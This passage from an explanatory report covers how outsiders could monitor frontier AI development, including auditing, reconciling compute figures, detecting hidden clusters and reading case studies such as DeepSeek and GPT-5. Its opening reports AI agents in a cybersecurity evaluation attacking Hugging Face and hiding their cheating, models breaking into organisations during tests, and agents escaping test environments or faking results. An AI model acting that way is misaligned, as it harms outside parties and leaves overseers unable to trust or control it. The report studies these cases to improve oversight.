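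California's law applies to models that a developer uses only internally, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue that this part applies because the agents tried to hide their cheating. They could also argue that it doesn't, because a developer should expect such behaviour in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. If OpenAI did file a report with the state, the public might not know.

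Other cases took longer to become public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. A case involving a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, became public only months after it happened. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack eight days after its peak ended. Hugging Face's early announcement probably helped, because OpenAI's investigators could match their records to a known attack.

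### What prices, chips and power would have shown

None of the other inputs would likely have revealed the attack while it was happening. OpenAI did not have to rent extra chips for it, so it probably did not affect rental prices. A chip registry would have shown the same chips in the same buildings as before.

The electricity use would also have looked ordinary. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had kept one H100 fully occupied, together they would have drawn about 1.7 MW, less than 0.2% of the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre. The tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started for the evaluation would have used about as much power as they did even if all of them had obeyed their instructions. The useful evidence was in the records of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and in what OpenAI's staff had noticed.

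The attack started in an evaluation. Capability evaluations might have shown beforehand that such an attack was possible, but they could not have shown that it was under way.

### Can outsiders trust an audit?

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues give Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI has very few leading developers, so its auditors could easily end up in the same position. Making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope the company will hire it again.

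Insurers could pay auditors instead, or the money could come from a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry. Insurers have a financial reason to want an accurate assessment because they pay when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one system because there is little evidence on which works best. For now, they want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited, much as AB 1405 proposed.

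Changing who pays would not solve the access problem, since even an unpaid evaluator like METR needs developers to grant it access. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the American agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted laws to require this access after serious incidents if companies refuse.

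METR has proposed a similar but voluntary approach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish the agents' instructions and the record of their actions after an incident, according to The Next Web. That would let many more people check the official account, although attackers might also learn from the records.

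Audits can also create false confidence. Financial auditors have long struggled with the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud. A clean AI audit could be even more misleading, because a developer may change its models within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every opinion should state its assurance level and the conditions it depends on, and should lapse automatically when those conditions change. An opinion on one version of a model would then expire when the developer replaced that version or gave it new tools.

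It may be hard to find enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. Cost should be less of an obstacle, since a $1 million audit would take about 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer above the Illinois revenue threshold. But if every large developer needs an auditor from 2028, some may hire firms that can check paperwork but not test a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron.

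## How are the separate inputs combined into one estimate?

Auditors, power meters and chip records produce figures in different units and for different dates. An analyst converts them into a common quantity, such as the amount of training a site could have done, and looks for contradictions. Some evidence is only a warning sign, such as unusual cooling equipment on a warehouse roof, and the analyst uses it to adjust a probability. With either method, weak evidence can look strong if two pieces of it come from the same source.

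### Reconciling the figures for one site

Imagine a data centre about the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in 2025, with 300 MW of power and 200,000 H100 chips. Its owner says it spent 90 days training one model there. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so they reach only part of that speed. This share is their utilisation. If it is 35%, the training compute is:

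200,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

With a utilisation of 25% to 45%, the total is between 3.8 × 10^26 and 6.9 × 10^26. Even the lower figure is nearly four times California's threshold, so an analyst who only wants to know whether the run crossed it doesn't need a better estimate of utilisation.

The same 90 days come to 432 million GPU-hours. At $2.77 an hour, they would rent for about $1.2 billion.

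| Figure | Record that could confirm it | Possible reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | Utility meter, turbine permits, satellite images of the cooling | Idle or missing chips if the reading is low; extra equipment if it is high |
| 200,000 chips | Invoices, a chip registry, an inspector's count | Chips in storage, moved or resold |
| 989 trillion FLOP per second | Chip model on the invoices | Other types of chip, or 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast |
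| 35% utilisation | Training logs | Breakdowns, or time spent on other work |
| 90 days | Job records, compared with the meter | Several short runs, or a longer run than the owner declared |
| $1.2 billion | Cloud contract or the developer's accounts | A discount, fewer chips or a shorter rental |

If 300 MW is the total supply, the site can run only about 172,000 of the 200,000 H100s at full power. Each chip, with its share of the equipment around it, draws 1.45 kilowatts, so all 200,000 would draw 290 MW. With a PUE of 1.2 to account for cooling, the whole site would need 348 MW.

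The missing 48 MW could have an innocent explanation. The 300 MW figure might cover only the computing equipment, or only the grid connection, with gas turbines supplying the rest. If neither is true, the estimate of training compute falls to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Utilisation could change the estimate by more than that, so the analyst would learn more from the training logs than from explaining the gap.

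The rental figure is a weaker check. An owner using its own chips pays no rent, so the $1.2 billion is only an estimate of what the time was worth. A developer that rents the site would have a payment in its accounts, but probably at a discounted rate. A payment of $800 million would mean $1.85 an hour, which is plausible for such a large customer. A payment of $300 million would mean 69 cents an hour, and the analyst should suspect that the developer had fewer chips or used them for less time. The price also has to come from the right year. At $2 an hour, closer to late-2025 rents, the same hours would cost $864 million.

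Even if all the outside records agree, they show only what the site could have done. To confirm that the site spent all 90 days on training, an auditor would need the job records and a way to check that they are genuine.

### Updating on a warning sign

An undeclared cluster has no declared figures to reconcile, so the analyst has to work with probabilities. Suppose 1% of the large industrial buildings in a region contain an undeclared AI cluster. This starting probability is called the prior. A satellite search for unusual cooling equipment flags half of the buildings with a cluster and 5% of those without one. A flag is therefore ten times as likely if a building contains a cluster as if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 10.

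Out of 1,000 buildings, the search flags 5 of the 10 that contain a cluster and about 50 of the other 990. Only about 9% of the flagged buildings contain a cluster. The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The table shows what different kinds of second signal would add.

| Evidence | Odds of a cluster | Probability |
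|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| First signal, likelihood ratio 10 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Second signal, independent, likelihood ratio 10 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Second signal, partly dependent, likelihood ratio 2 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Second signal, repeating the first one's source | 10 to 99 | 9% |

The last row might describe a newspaper article about the satellite image. Once the image exists, the article is equally likely to appear whether or not the building contains a cluster, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays near 9%.

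Signals can be dependent even when different people collect them with different equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists infrared images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers among the ways to find undeclared data centres. Suppose the second signal is a utility record showing a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that buildings with a lot of refrigeration have such loads too. A frozen-food warehouse could therefore trigger both the cooling search and the power search. If half the buildings with clusters have a flat load, and a quarter of the buildings without clusters that the satellite search flagged also have one, the second likelihood ratio is only 2. A customs record of AI servers arriving at the address would be much better evidence, because the operator of a frozen-food warehouse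 has no reason to import them.

The result also depends on the prior, which is often the least certain number. Two independent signals with likelihood ratios of 10 each raise the probability that a building contains a cluster to 9% if one building in a thousand contains one, and to 84% if one in twenty does. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the same problem in software that detects AI-written essays. A score of "98% AI-generated" isn't the probability that a student cheated unless the software accounts for how common AI-written essays are in that class. A monitor should therefore publish its likelihood ratios separately from its prior, so that readers who disagree about the prior can use their own.

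A search that finds nothing is also evidence, but usually weaker evidence than a detection. In the example, a building that the satellite search does not flag still has about a 0.5% chance of containing a cluster, compared with 1% before the search. If the search could never have found the cluster, a negative result does not change the estimate. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that about half of the new algorithms in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Repeated satellite searches that found nothing would therefore not lower the estimated probability of secret research on that scale.

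### Common-source error in real data

GDELT Cloud, a commercial data service, republishes Epoch AI's datasets on AI models, chips, data centres, chip sales and company finances. The service discloses this and asks users to credit Epoch AI. But if a monitor automatically imported data from both sources, they would agree about every data centre, and its confidence might rise even though the second source only repeated the first.

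Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of untraced chips also takes all its totals from Epoch AI, so it can't confirm Epoch AI's data.

| Figures that seem to agree | What they share | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and GDELT Cloud on a site's power | GDELT Cloud copies Epoch AI's files | Utility meter |
| Epoch AI and SpaceX on the size of Colossus 2 | Epoch AI used SpaceX's filing | Cooling equipment in satellite images |
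| CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI on smuggled chips | The later estimates both draw on the CNAS study | Seized records of smugglers' sales |
| Chips produced and chips with a known owner | Both rest on estimates of chip sales | Chipmakers' production records |

The analyst can find such links by tracing each figure back to its earliest record and asking which other figures would change if that record were wrong. If SpaceX had overstated the number of chips at Colossus 2 by 20%, Epoch AI's estimate would also be about 20% too high, and so would any copy of it, but the number of cooling units in the images would stay the same. All four figures therefore come from two sources, the company and the images.

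### Matching records and keeping ranges

Before comparing two records, the analyst must check that they describe the same company and the same site. GDELT Cloud gives each organisation a single identifier, so a search for Nvidia brings up its chips, its sales and news about it. This also helps with renamed companies, such as SpaceXAI, which appears as xAI in older records. Some sites, such as Colossus 1, are owned by one company and rented by another, so the analyst also needs separate entries for the owner and the user.

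Mistaking two companies for one can change a total considerably. American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers through a buyer identified in the indictment only as "Company-1". Epoch AI thinks Company-1 and Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, are different companies, and notes that press reports name other suppliers for Megaspeed. The two cases involve about 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 282,000 in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. An analyst who treated them as one company and kept only the larger figure would undercount the total by about two-fifths.

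The opposite mistake is to count the same chips twice. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, and its article repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products. Some of those chips may be the ones in the indictment, but Epoch AI could not determine how many.

Governments could match records more reliably. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities obtain several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors and compare them with the clusters companies declare. A company that had bought 10,000 chips but declared no cluster would be an obvious candidate to inspect first.

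The analyst should be equally careful with dates. If a company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 26% in three months, so comparing a chip count from March with a power reading from June would produce a gap of that size even if both were correct. The analyst should record both the measurement date and the publication date of each figure, and allow for the months between the sale of a chip and its first use.

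Analysts should also keep the range for each figure. For the 200,000-chip site, suppose the number of working chips is between 172,000 and 200,000, utilisation is between 25% and 45%, and the run lasted between 60 and 90 days. Multiplying the lowest values gives 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP and multiplying the highest gives 6.9 × 10^26. That range is probably too wide, because the three figures are unlikely to all be at their lowest together. Analysts often have a computer draw a random value for each figure and multiply them, repeat this thousands of times, and report the middle 90% of the results.

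Random draws can also make the range too narrow. To combine its two estimates of chip smuggling to China, Epoch AI averaged the draws.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from legal supply | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Average of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The low end of the combined range is higher than the low end of either range that went into it. This is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors, which would partly cancel out. But both methods rely on five of the same smuggling cases, so their errors may be related. The analyst could instead treat the two estimates as alternatives and take each draw from one or the other, which by a rough calculation gives a range of about 200,000 to 1.9 million. Epoch AI did allow for related errors within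 the resale estimate. It divided 2025 into three periods and gave them a shared random factor, because adding three unrelated draws would have made the year's total look too certain.

Averaging can also hide the reason for a disagreement. If a registry lists 200,000 chips and the power supply can run only 120,000, the average of 160,000 is probably wrong. A more useful record would include both figures, the possible explanations for the gap, and the evidence that could show which explanation is right.

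Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's when both count chips, but 47% higher when both count H100-equivalents. Roughly half the disagreement is therefore about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were the newer B200s and B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Better evidence about which models were seized would bring the two estimates closer together, while another count of vendors would not explain that part of the gap.

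### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues have the most detailed plan for combining independent checks. It is for governments that want to verify an agreement on AI, so it assumes that a state may be trying to cheat. They divide the task into four subgoals:

- The declared training and other work really took place as described.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
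- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules with a large amount of compute, meaning as much as thousands of advanced chips can do in several months.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of being caught, even if the first three checks improved to 99%. A second, independent method with a 30% chance of finding hidden sites would raise the overall chance to 51%, since the cheat would have to escape both. If both methods fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%. Baker and colleagues add that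 a cheat might combine several violations, each too small for its own check to detect.

This is why they want several layers, each a set of similar methods that covers all four subgoals.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Early versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
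| Physical sensors | Devices measure power and other signals, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Needs research, new devices and secure places to do the checking |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | In use for other purposes |

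The chip layer would give the most direct view of the work, but it may require replacing the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors could be added to existing machines, but sensors need to be combined with other methods. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, but that the limit is much tighter when the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

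The layers that rely on people are the most practical for now, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. Large projects have many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. These numbers could fall as AI does more of the work, and a government could restrict a secret project to a few people it trusts. Anyone who has to tamper with chips or build a hidden site to defeat the technical layers can also expose the attempt.

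Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect most methods to need years of research, but they think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately.

Baker and colleagues' plan uses satellite images, open sources, financial audits and information from suppliers only as supplements. A determined state could forge accounts or put a data centre underground. Much of what an outside monitor can collect today falls into these categories. This weakness matters more for ruling out a secret state project than for tracking companies that publish their plans. Supplementary evidence may be useful even if a state can evade it, because forging accounts or building underground involves more people who might talk.

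### One index or a dashboard

A monitor could publish its results as a composite index or as a dashboard, which displays the inputs side by side. An index is easy to follow over time and to use in a rule, such as a requirement for extra inspections above a certain score. But changes in the inputs can cancel out and leave the index the same. Suppose a monitor scores each of six inputs from 0 to 100 and publishes the average. In March, all six score 50. In June, capability evaluations score 90, chip rents score 10 and the rest are unchanged. The index is still 50, although something important has probably happened.

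The designer also has to choose weights. Chip rents depend on both supply and demand, so it isn't clear whether a rise in rents should push the index up or down. The Epoch Capabilities Index has less of this problem, since a higher score on any of its tests means a better result. Megawatts, dollars and audit findings don't measure one underlying thing the way those tests do.

A dashboard would make the June disagreement obvious, but it can hide errors shared by inputs from the same source. Six panels look like six pieces of evidence even if three of them depend on the same company filing. A dashboard also leaves readers to combine the inputs themselves. One official could point to falling rents and another to rising test scores, and neither would have to state a probability that might later turn out to be wrong.

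A better arrangement would be a dashboard that shows the original source of each figure, together with probabilities for a few precise questions, such as whether any developer has trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without declaring it. The monitor would publish its prior, the likelihood ratio it gave each signal and any unresolved disagreement. Others could then check whether events it considered 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. This check could take decades for hidden clusters, because they are rare and may never come to light. The monitor could build a track record sooner on ordinary questions, such as how many chips a company will report in its next filing.

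## What happened when the inputs disagreed?

When DeepSeek released its cheap models in the winter of 2024–25, share prices and technical evidence supported different conclusions. Later in 2025, GPT-5 scored higher than its predecessor, although its training run was probably smaller. In 2026, several measures of whether AI is speeding up AI research seem to contradict one another. Nobody was running a combined monitoring system during these episodes, so any account of what it would have shown is a reconstruction made with hindsight.

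### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that anyone could download, and described its training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections made for export to China. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek claimed scores comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta needed 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many, to get similar or worse results from Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

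On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% on 27 January. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) called this the largest one-day loss of market value by any company. Dell, Oracle and Supermicro each fell at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW.

Little of the technical evidence was new that day. The V3 paper had been public for a month, and investors had already had four trading days to study R1. Fortune had written about the company the week before (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*). A careful reader could have learned in December that R1 was coming, because the V3 paper describes using a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

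Analysts could also have checked V3's training compute in December. Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter (learned number) that the model uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second. That is about 35% of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 17% in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. The claim was therefore physically plausible. Anyone could download the model to confirm its size and test scores, but outsiders could not check the number of chips or the amount of training data, and some people doubted DeepSeek's figures.

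The physical inputs would have contributed little. A cluster of 2,048 H800s draws about 3 MW, which a satellite search would probably miss. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was also only a third of the AI Act's threshold.

It was an easy mistake to compare the $5.576 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which also run experiments and serve customers. The V3 paper, which analysts already had in January 2025, states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts didn't yet know how large the excluded share might be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, and a later estimate that found similar ratios at Chinese companies. At that ratio, the compute for developing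 V3 would have cost about $56 million.

People explained the fall in different ways. *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune from that day, emphasised the threat to American dominance, which would hurt American AI developers more directly than a chipmaker. Another explanation was that developers might need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. But cheaper AI can increase the demand for chips if people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work as a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning the use of more compute when a model answers. Nvidia had an interest in describing it that way, but DeepSeek's chief executive had also said that the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, was holding his company back.

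Later demand fits Nvidia's explanation best. The computing power that chipmakers sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total stock was growing 3.3-fold a year. Investors weren't necessarily foolish to sell, since there could have been a real risk of a collapse in chip demand even though it didn't happen. But if they thought a collapse would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall would mean that they considered one 34 percentage points more likely than before, which seems too large a change for the evidence available.

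The paper and the downloadable model were the most informative inputs. In December, a monitor with all the inputs could have concluded that a company with about 2,000 export-grade chips had probably trained a model close to the frontier, and that more organisations might be able to do the same than it had thought. The share price was not a good reason to revise that conclusion in January.

### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

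OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but in September Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5's final training run had very likely used less compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

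The explanation is how developers divide up training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer improves the model with selected examples and reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, they learned to get much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that with these methods, a developer could get the same performance from a tenth of the pre-training compute. The table shows Epoch AI's illustration of this.

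| Method | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Post-training for reasoning | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

Pre-training still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from having ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

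A monitor that ranked models by training compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, yet most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

The shift to reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define and detect. A developer can have a large model write training data for a smaller one, and it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute spent on the larger one. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, so a classifier that uses chip readings to tell training from inference might mislabel part of a training run. A model that reasons at length can also do better if its user pays for more inference, so its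 training compute alone doesn't determine what it can do.

OpenAI's spending was a better guide to how much compute it used for development than the size of one training run. Its research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to cost $9 billion in 2025, so OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports and an assumption about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a monitor that counted only final training runs would have missed most of the compute OpenAI used.

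Observers also disagreed about what the release of GPT-5 meant. According to the opinion piece *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, many people in Washington quickly decided that the model was a failure and that AI would not improve much more, while stock prices barely moved. The market's reaction turned out to be more accurate, but stable prices are weak evidence because investors may not have been thinking about capabilities.

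In August 2025, a monitor could have concluded from rising test scores and research spending that OpenAI was still making progress. The estimate of a smaller final training run came weeks later. It should have led the monitor to look for a change in training methods, since the test scores had already ruled out a weaker model as the explanation.

Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its public data doesn't show whether this happened, because the largest run it lists is still Grok 4's.

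### Is AI speeding up AI research?

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its Claude models do. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

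Anthropic also found in September that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way. Both findings can be true. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise the AI, or larger, because AI also helps with the rest of the work.

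The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Claude led 26% of the work in August | Measures the share of work, not its speed |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 14 points a year since September 2024 | Leaves out unreleased models |
| OpenAI's research tasks, as Naam interprets them | Task length grew much more slowly than METR's trend | Covers one company's tasks |
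| OpenAI's inference for internal coding | Its share of research compute grew 100-fold in the six months to July | The starting share is unknown |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Models improved about 1.9 times as fast as before | Much of the evidence is secret |

The Epoch index does not show a clear acceleration in 2026. Epoch AI thinks a faster trend began in early 2024, and an earlier estimate, with data to December 2025, put that trend at about 15 points a year. Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview looked like a break from the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that faster progress had begun, but one model can be an outlier.

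In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices on a small scale. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He also thought compute prices might be rising, which could happen because better algorithms made each chip more valuable or because chips were in short supply.

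Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch index requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. They assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. One extra point would therefore have to increase research effort by at least 15% to produce another. If it adds less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

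They then estimate the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had little proven effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound increase of about 9% per point. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself, even using the staff's figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. The table repeats the calculation with the lower productivity gains from a METR survey of technical workers, which they also cite.

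| Productivity gain over 16 points | Increase per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 7 times |

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The lowest productivity gain in the table falls within that range, so much of the disagreement may be about how much AI helps researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's further argument that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the loop has probably been getting stronger, so an average over the past two years may understate its current strength.

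Staff surveys are weak evidence for the productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

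The most important newer evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. However, the 80% is only a guess, and METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–25. This differs from Anthropic's September finding but doesn't confirm that a doubling has happened and lasted.

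Progress at Anthropic could have sped up without changing the public trend, because the study included unreleased models and the public frontier depends on the best model from any company. A pace of 1.9 times is also compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself, because Anthropic kept adding staff and chips, and the acceleration may have depended on them.

Several forecasters brought their timelines forward after the METR study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi objects that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their internal pace. A monitor would still have reason to update, because outsiders had now examined Anthropic's records. But it should not treat the study as fully independent of Anthropic's claims, since both rely on the company's data. Cunningham works at METR, so his paper and the study are not entirely independent either.

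From the evidence available in December 2026, a monitor could conclude that AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic and, with less confidence, at other companies. The monitor would not have good evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining. It is too early to know which measure was the most informative. The most useful addition would be data on how much developers spend on inference for their own research, since Cunningham and colleagues found almost no such data.

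### Patterns in the three cases

Most of the apparent contradictions came from comparing different quantities: the cost of V3's training run with the cost of developing the model, GPT-5's final run with OpenAI's total effort, and the share of research that Claude leads with the speed of that research. A monitor that defined each quantity before comparing them would have avoided much of the confusion.

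Papers and evaluations were better guides to the models than share prices. But in all three cases, an important missing fact was how a developer divided its compute between experiments, training and inference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed its metrics partly for that reason. Outsiders still depend almost entirely on what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

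Three chosen cases cannot show how accurate a combined system would be. These three are well known because the inputs disagreed, so they can't be used to estimate how often all the inputs agree and are wrong. Even if a system had been right in three cases picked at random, its true accuracy could still be low, since a system that is right only 37% of the time would get three out of three about once in 20 attempts. Measuring its accuracy would require many forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

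## What do nuclear safeguards, test-ban monitoring and bank supervision show about combining sources?

Other fields have combined different kinds of evidence for decades. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a country's nuclear material accounts can balance while it runs a hidden weapons programme. Test-ban monitors use one kind of sensor to locate an explosion and another to confirm that it was nuclear. Bank supervisors have the most experience with market prices, which have helped them a little, mainly in the few months before a bank's rating changes.

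### Nuclear accounts and Iraq's hidden programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't using nuclear material to make them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these countries declare all their nuclear material. For each plant, inspectors then calculate a balance of the kind that the chip-accounting proposals imitate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

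Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 594 kg left. Six kilograms are missing, which is less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But a 1% error in measuring the 8,000 kg would be 80 kg, enough for roughly ten bombs. Inspectors can't rule out a diversion at a plant this large through accounting alone, so they also seal containers and install cameras.

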